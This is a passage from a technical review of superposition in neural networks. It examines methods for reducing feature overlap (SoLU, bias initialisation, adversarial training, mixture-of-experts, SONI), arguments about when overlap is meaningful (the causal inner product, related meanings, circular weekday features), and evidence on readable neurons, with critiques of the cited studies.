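SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The input (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1.42, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same length, becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). In this example, a feature keeps 71% of its length when it is on one neuron and 25% when it is spread over four. This difference can push training toward aligning features with neurons.

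On its own, SoLU made language models perform like standard models that were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, removed this loss in performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters.

To test interpretability, members of the team examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if, after a minute or two, they found one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about one standard error with so few neurons. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU did not cause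 the whole gain.

LayerNorm also lets the network avoid the competition. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which reduces its length from 1.41 to 0.52. LayerNorm then turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1). With four neurons, LayerNorm's output has length 2 for almost any input, so it undoes the suppression. Anyone who inspects the neurons before LayerNorm will therefore see only weak activations for a feature that strongly affects later layers.

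Elhage and colleagues found signs of such hidden features. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but when an author sorted about a thousand examples of its activity, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. The team also later lost confidence in its main measure, because a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires weakly.

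More recent work makes a special activation function seem less necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and used these neurons to trace how models produce their outputs. Neither changing the activation function nor using ordinary MLP neurons as features removes overlap from the residual stream.

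### Steering training towards monosemantic neurons

Networks can perform equally well with very different neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were active at a time. Because the matrix was fixed, training could change which features each neuron responded to but not how the features overlapped in the input.

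With ordinary starting weights, the number of monosemantic neurons depended on the learning rate, while the loss stayed the same. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting every bias near −1. At first no neuron fired, so the network could not learn. They used weight decay to move the biases gradually towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched it off for the second half of training.

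A negative bias filters out small false signals, as in the toy model of superposition. Here, those signals come from random overlaps of about 1/8 between features. Networks that started with a negative bias learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature at every learning rate tested. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, one more than the number of input dimensions, and they mainly made a linear correction to the output.

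The best network trained with an L1 penalty was about as monosemantic but had a slightly higher loss. The bias method was less reliable on a harder task, calculating absolute values, where it also needed a high learning rate or slower weight decay.

These results suggest that some polysemanticity is avoidable. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly concluded that random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and that training can then reinforce this overlap even if there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

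The toy network had twice as many neurons as features. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss than the less monosemantic ones. Removing connections to reduce the compute needed for wide layers also raised the loss considerably. When about 128 features were active at once (twice the number of input dimensions), almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

### Adversarial training

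An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to cause a large error. Overlapping features make such attacks easier, because an attacker can activate many features slightly and let their interference add up. In the toy model of superposition, leaving aside its ReLU, an input change of length ε can shift the reading of feature i by as much as

ε √(Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²)

The sum under the root is one feature's share of the sum-of-squares penalty. For orthogonal directions of length 1, the largest shift is ε. For 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the sum averages at least 100/20 = 5 across features, so the root-mean-square of their largest shifts is at least 2.2ε however training arranges the directions. The network can get below this limit only by storing fewer features or storing them more weakly.

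In their toy-model study, Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training to reduce superposition, but prioritized other approaches because it was complex and resource-intensive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the average interference was about half as large after adversarial training.

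Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18, an image classifier. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of versions with standard training. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. However, activations that vary along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, whatever the angles between features.

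Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy model to test which features adversarial training removes. In the clearest experiment, Elimadi multiplied the strengths of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training eliminated exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, from 78% to 90%. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

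Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features that attacks can easily disrupt. The experiment's design made this result very likely. By the paper's formula, an attack could change the input by a vector of length about 1, while a weak feature's strength was never above 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm any weak feature. But weakness doesn't fully explain the result, because adversarial training also removed more features than ordinary training when all features were equally strong. The limit above explains this, since storing fewer features makes the reading of each remaining one harder to attack.

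The surviving features were not orthogonal. When the features were equally strong, the signed cosines between a surviving feature and the others added up to nearly −1, whereas in a fully orthogonal set they would add up to 0. Elimadi interprets this as a sign of opposite pairs, but the sum is −1 whenever all the directions add up to zero. This is also true of three directions at 120° and of the regular pentagon, so the sum does not identify the arrangement.

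### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model can reduce interference by keeping features in separate subnetworks, called experts. If the router sends each input to only one expert, features stored in different experts cannot interfere because they are never read together. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this with a version of the toy model. In an example with 20 features, an ordinary network with six dimensions represented ten features, while three experts with two dimensions each represented eight, with interference only within each expert.

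They then compared larger networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. One had no experts, and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. The network without experts had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The abstract's suggestion that such models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" is therefore too strong for these experiments.

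The trend in features per dimension may also be partly an artefact of how the score is calculated. The score is an average over experts, weighted by use and then divided by the number active at once. The paper describes the weights both as the probability that an expert is used and as its average share of the output. If they are shares, they already add up to 1, so the division would lower the score by a factor of two for the network with 10 experts, which used two at a time, and by a factor of five for the network with 20, which used five.

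The router's starting weights also mattered. In networks with ten experts of ten dimensions each, Chaudhari and colleagues assigned a different group of features to each expert at the start of training. Each network then represented about ten features cleanly, compared with about seven after ordinary initialisation. Both numbers are small for networks with 100 features and 100 dimensions.

### Interference in vision networks

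In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress interference in real networks and measured how much accuracy fell. They added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to the end of each bottleneck, a block that expands or reduces the number of channels, in small image classifiers. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table gives the approximate loss of accuracy for blocks that originally used batch normalisation or LayerNorm.

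| Block design | With batch normalisation | With LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | nearly 50% | 17% |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | 6% | 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the first two designs, in their usual form with batch normalisation, depend on interference and therefore scale poorly at very small sizes. Other results in the paper make this doubtful. The original MobileNetV3 was among the networks SoLU damaged most, yet its channels were already mostly close to orthogonal. SoLU made them more aligned, the opposite of the intended effect. Changing only the normalisation cut the loss for MobileNeXt from 42% to 4%, so SoLU may just work badly with batch normalisation.

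They also designed a block called NoDepth, which uses LayerNorm and passes the expanded channels around the rest of the block. On ImageNet, it outperformed MobileNetV2 and V3 at small sizes. NoDepth changes several parts of the design at once, so its accuracy is not good evidence that reducing interference helped. They did not test whether any of the networks were easier to interpret.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, placed a vision transformer's units on a grid and penalised differences between neighbouring units' weights, which pushes weight vectors together instead of apart. At the highest penalty, the average number of active SAE latents fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. The neurons' average monosemanticity score, a measure of interpretability, was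 practically unchanged, at 0.236 compared with 0.234.

The drop in active latents is weak evidence of less superposition. Accuracy alone explained 72% of the variation in the number of active latents across the nine networks. The paper also describes an SAE in which only 32 of 2,048 latents should be active at a time, which is incompatible with averages above 1,000.

The penalty had a clearer effect on groups of neurons. Ranka and colleagues copied the activations of the 16 neurons most active for a class from one image into another. Without the penalty, this changed the class score 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random neurons. With the highest penalty, it changed the score 2.79 times as much. The penalty can therefore concentrate influence on a class in fewer neurons, even if each neuron still responds to as many classes as before.

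### Isolating one feature with noise

For some purposes, only a few features need to be free of interference, such as one that a developer wants to monitor or delete. Selective orthogonalisation via noise injection (SONI), introduced in 2026, fine-tunes a network to isolate one chosen feature without adding a penalty to the loss. If û is the target direction at length 1 and h is the activation vector, training replaces h with

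h + σ g(c) ξ û

Here c is the cosine similarity between h and û, ξ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the overall strength of the noise. The function g is zero when h is orthogonal to the target or exactly aligned with it. In between, the noise grows with the overlap until h is nearly aligned with the target. Activations that point the opposite way also receive noise, to keep the network from representing another feature in the direction opposite the target.

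If s is the size of the noise on a given input, it adds an expected squared error to the linear readings of

s² Σⱼ ⟨wⱼ, û⟩²

Training can lower this error by turning the other features away from the target. SONI therefore resembles a sum-of-squares penalty restricted to one row of the Gram matrix.

The developers first applied it to the toy model with five features in two dimensions, where ordinary training had arranged the features in a pentagon. After fine-tuning, the target feature was orthogonal to two of the others, and the other two had disappeared. Only one line in a plane is perpendicular to the target, so the two remaining non-target features have to point in opposite directions along that line to be distinguishable. The average error rose only slightly, probably because each feature was rarely active.

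SONI also worked in toy models with up to 1,600 features, as long as no more than about one feature was active per input on average. When more were active, the target itself began to shrink. This happened because the sum above includes the target's own squared length. If the target is active together with another feature, h points between the two directions and receives noise, which also disturbs the target's reading. Training can reduce this disturbance by shrinking the target.

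This is a serious obstacle for language models, whose SAEs often have 20 to 100 active latents per token. Nobody has reported testing SONI on a language model, or testing whether it makes steering or deleting a feature more precise.

### The capacity cost of a clean feature

In the five-feature example, all the extra capacity that SONI gives the target feature is taken from other features. Capacity is Shi and colleagues' term for a feature's share of a dimension, which the toy-model study calls dimensionality. The capacities of all features in a layer can add up to at most m, the layer's number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 2/5, for a total of 2. After SONI, the target has a capacity of 1, two other features have 1/2 each, and the remaining two have none, so the total is still 2.

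Making every feature orthogonal is the most restrictive case, because a layer can then keep at most m features. Shi and colleagues measure the benefit of superposition by comparing a network's reconstruction with that of the best orthogonal network of the same width. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the orthogonal network would lose one feature entirely, however rare the features are.

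Isolating a few features raises the minimum overlap among the others much less in a wide layer. If k features each get their own dimension, the others have to share the remaining m − k. The table shows how much this raises the lowest possible mean squared overlap among the other features, using the Welch calculation for 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions.

| Isolated features | Dimensions left for the others | Increase in their minimum overlap |
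|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,303 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 2,204 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,304 | 79% |

In two dimensions, one clean feature took half the space and eliminated two others. Geometrically, a layer of this width could hold a hundred clean features with little extra crowding, but not thousands. The effect on a model's performance could be larger, because isolating a feature also removes any overlap that the model uses in its computations.

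## Cases where features should not be orthogonal

Training that removes the overlap between two features can do harm if they overlap for a good reason. Related concepts may overlap because their meanings overlap. The days of the week seem to be represented in a plane, where seven directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. A more basic problem is that the angle between two directions may not mean anything, because it can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

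### Angles and coordinates

Suppose two features have the directions e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The shear (x, y) → (x + y, y) leaves e₁ in place but moves e₂ to (1, 1), so the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71. If the next layer's weights subtract y from the first coordinate, the network computes the same function as before.

Re-mixing can also make overlapping directions orthogonal without reducing the interference between features. Let W be the matrix with columns w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.3, 0.954). Multiplying the activations by W⁻¹ moves these directions to e₁ and e₂, so a penalty on their cosine falls to zero. If the next layer originally read the first feature along w₁, it must now read along Wᵀw₁ = (1, 0.3) to compensate for the re-mixing. Adding one unit of the second feature therefore raises the reading of the first by 0.3, as it did before.

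The freedom to shear activations without changing the network's output is complete only between two linear steps. A later layer usually cannot undo a shear that comes before a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. In a transformer's residual stream, normalisation limits the freedom because a shear changes the lengths of some activation vectors more than others. Rotations preserve all lengths, but they also preserve all cosines. Plain cosines in the residual stream are therefore less arbitrary than they would be if any shear were allowed, although this does not make them meaningful.

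### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a meaningful inner product. They studied the last step of a language model, where a vector λ(x) represents the text so far, x, and a vector γ(y) represents each possible next word, y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A can change the angles between the vectors, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot favour one of these sets of angles over another.

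In this framework, pairs of words that differ in only one respect define a concept. For gender, the pairs include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") point the same way, their common direction γ̄ represents the concept. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without changing the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable.

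Each concept W also has a steering direction λ̄, which makes W more likely when added to λ(x) but does not affect separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that, for every concept Z separable from W,

λ̄_W · γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W · γ̄_Z = 0

The second condition puts one concept's steering direction at right angles to another's reading direction, like the bi-orthogonality penalty on SAEs.

A causal inner product has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, with M chosen so that the reading directions of separable concepts have an inner product of zero. If there are enough separable concepts, multiplying a reading direction by M gives the steering direction for the same concept. To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that one concept's value in a random vocabulary word gives little information about the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French hardly helps predict whether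 it refers to a man or a woman. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes a version in which M is Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then using the ordinary inner product.

The shear shows how this works. If the word vectors had the identity as their covariance matrix before the shear, they have

Σ = [2 1; 1 1], Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

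after it. The reading directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but their causal inner product is zero. The steering directions are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and each is at right angles to the other concept's reading direction. Steering is therefore free of side effects, even though the steering directions have a cosine of −0.71 with each other. A penalty on plain cosines would try to change them anyway.

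In the 2023 language model LLaMA-2, separable concepts were close to orthogonal under the causal inner product. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives gender, translation from English to French, and the relation between a country and its capital as examples. But the essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the whitening used to compute this inner product makes nearly everything look orthogonal. In its tests, words for joy had almost no component along a "sadness" direction, although opposites should have a negative one. Nonsense categories that grouped "toaster" with "penguin" gave the same pattern, as did random word vectors from an untrained model.

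The number of dimensions explains the cosines near zero. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal. With fewer dimensions, random vectors still have typical cosines of only 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. A large cosine between two differences may arise only because both subtract the same word. If all word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, "roi" − "king" and "король" − "king" would still have a cosine of 0.5.

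The causal inner product is therefore a better argument against plain cosines than a ready replacement for them. Its usual form also depends on word vectors, which a hidden layer does not have. A penalty could instead use the inner products between feature directions and the vectors with which later layers read other features. Re-mixing cannot change these, because

(A⁻ᵀr)ᵀ(Aw) = rᵀw

for any reading vector r, direction w and invertible matrix A. To use such a penalty, however, researchers would first have to find out how the later layers read each feature.

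### Overlap between related meanings

Even in well-chosen coordinates, two concepts may overlap because people associate them. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared language models with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. They analysed 301 words and 28 scales. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one embedding (input vector) from the other in each pair, and averaged the normalised differences to get a direction. A word's score on the scale was the cosine between its embedding and that direction.

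In three Gemma 3 models, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings was between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. Many pairs of scales were nearly orthogonal, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.03. Pairs of scales with higher cosines also tended to have more strongly correlated human ratings, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures in the 12-billion-parameter model.

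Three principal components captured 40% to 55% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with about 11% if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The main component ran from bad to good, as it did in the survey. A language model's embedding space has ample room for 28 orthogonal directions, so lack of room does not explain why the scales overlap.

Kozlowski and colleagues then steered individual words. For instance, they moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The model's answers moved towards "kind". Across all pairs of scales, the size of the off-target effect rose roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and was smaller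 but still substantial in the larger ones.

The interference formula predicts this result, since the false reading is proportional to the inner product. But the result could also be a reasonable inference if the model has learned that beautiful things tend to be kind. Steering with only the part of "beautiful" that is orthogonal to "kind" would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still judged winter kinder, the association would not depend on the overlap in the embeddings.

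Kozlowski and colleagues suspect that forcing such features to be orthogonal would distort them. When they whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. This is indirect evidence about orthogonality penalties, because whitening also magnifies directions along which the embeddings vary little, and these may be mostly noise.

The distortion grows with the number of concepts that overlap. Two directions with a cosine of 0.2 become orthogonal if each turns by 6°, a small change. If 28 directions all had cosines of 0.2 with one another, each would have to turn by about 18° to reach the nearest orthogonal set. The component they all share would shrink from 23% of each direction's squared length to 4%. If that component represented "good", the new directions for "kind" and "beautiful" would lose much of what they have in common.

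A dictionary can avoid this loss by giving the shared part its own direction. Let g, k and b be orthogonal unit vectors for "good", for what is specific to kindness and for what is specific to beauty. The combinations

0.45g + 0.89k and 0.45g + 0.89b

have a cosine of 0.2, although the three parts do not overlap at all. This is how the earlier example combined "animal" with what is special about dogs. Someone could steer with b alone to change beauty without kindness, or include g to keep the usual association. As in that example, sparsity works against such a split.

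Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predict a similar arrangement for categories. In their theory, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", but not to "mammal" itself. They report support for the theory in Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts, but they use the whitened inner product, so this evidence is open to the same objection.

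### Features that occupy a plane

Some concepts, such as days and months, lie on circles instead of along single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, moving forward two days is a rotation by 103° from any starting day. The cosine between two days is 0.62 if they are neighbours, −0.22 if they are two days apart and −0.90 if they are three days apart. A plane contains at most two mutually orthogonal directions, so no training can make all seven days orthogonal in it. Seven orthogonal directions could also support this arithmetic, since one matrix can map each day to the next, but they would need seven dimensions instead of two.

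A model's activations for the days of the week can form a circle even if the points between the days don't represent anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations along this curve at constant speed in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. In layers near the output, it changed more smoothly, as earlier work had found.

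Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the points between days represent the time of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction for "late" or "early", outside the plane of the days, changed it by one to two hours. Activations for prompts that were ambiguous between two days mostly stayed in line with one of the days, rather than between the two, but moved closer to the centre of the circle.

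These results suggest that the days of the week are seven separate states that share a plane. Gupta and colleagues point out that the results may not extend to features that vary continuously, such as colour. Either way, the directions for the days overlap, so a penalty on pairs of directions would discourage a useful arrangement.

An SAE might also spend many latents on one common curved feature and miss rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. With 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbouring directions are 15° apart and have a cosine of 0.97.

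Their mathematical model shows when this could happen. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many latents would find only about six times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single curved feature took up so many of the latents. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped helping.

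When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, an orthogonality penalty would discourage latents from crowding around that circle, but it might also remove the latents that are easiest to interpret. Four latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can reconstruct every point on the circle, and OrtSAE's penalty on them is zero because it ignores negative cosines. If Monday is at 0°, Tuesday activates the first latent at 0.62 and the second at 0.78, so the second latent does not represent any one day. Seven latents, one for each day, would be easier to name, but each would have a squared cosine of 0.39 with its nearest neighbour.

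The usual reply is to require orthogonality between the subspaces of different features and to allow any angles within them. If the columns of Sᵢ are an orthonormal basis for the subspace of feature i, a suitable penalty is

Σᵢ≠ₖ ‖SᵢᵀSₖ‖²_F

For features with one dimension each, this is the sum of squared cosines. Michaud and colleagues also assume that subspaces are orthogonal but latents within one subspace may overlap. The weekday results fit this assumption too. The main direction for the time of day was at 88° to the plane of the days, although a random direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically be at almost 89°.

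Applying such a penalty requires knowing which latents belong to the same feature, and this can't be determined from angles alone. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and their overlap is useful. In the earlier example of absorption, "animal" and a latent that merges "animal" with "dog" have a cosine of 0.71, and the penalties are meant to remove this kind of overlap.

Subspaces may not be enough if the meaning of a vector depends on its length. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one behaviour but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. No angle between directions could predict these effects. But Hewitt optimised the vectors to produce them, so the results show that a model can respond this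 way, not how often it does. When Mueller and colleagues steered SAE features in pairs, the effects were almost perfectly additive.

### Readable neurons and overlapping outputs

Penalties on feature overlap may also address a smaller problem than researchers assumed. Much of the concern about overlap began with polysemantic neurons, but Cammarata no longer attributes the best-known examples to superposition. In one circuit of InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing the car feature there.

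Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, whereas superposition predicts that smaller networks will pack unrelated features together.

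The figures for language models are less certain. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as a single concept that grew, but a stricter judge might count two.

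A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of neurons, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random texts, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

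The sparsity result may not hold equally well in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token when all were allowed the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Tracing a large model's computation would therefore mean inspecting many more neurons, even if each were easy to understand.

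Shone and Dunlap's study of neuron outputs comes closer to the directions that penalties act on, because each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Such cases help explain why they rarely found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once. They also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

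The output vectors of clean neurons can still overlap. A transformer layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so even the output vectors from a single layer cannot all be orthogonal. Linsefors similarly expects superposition in the residual stream, because information needs to be compressed much more there than in the neurons. The evidence on clean neurons therefore weakens the case for penalties meant to make neurons monosemantic, but the interference that penalties on residual-stream directions target remains.

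Some of the overlap between output vectors is probably useful. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. If several neurons help produce the answer "John", their output vectors should point partly in the same direction so that their contributions add up. Pushing those vectors toward orthogonality would weaken their combined effect.

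Readable neurons could also reduce the need for SAEs and for correcting their faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons' output vectors for steering, without first training a dictionary or making any directions orthogonal. The vectors worked about as well as trained methods.
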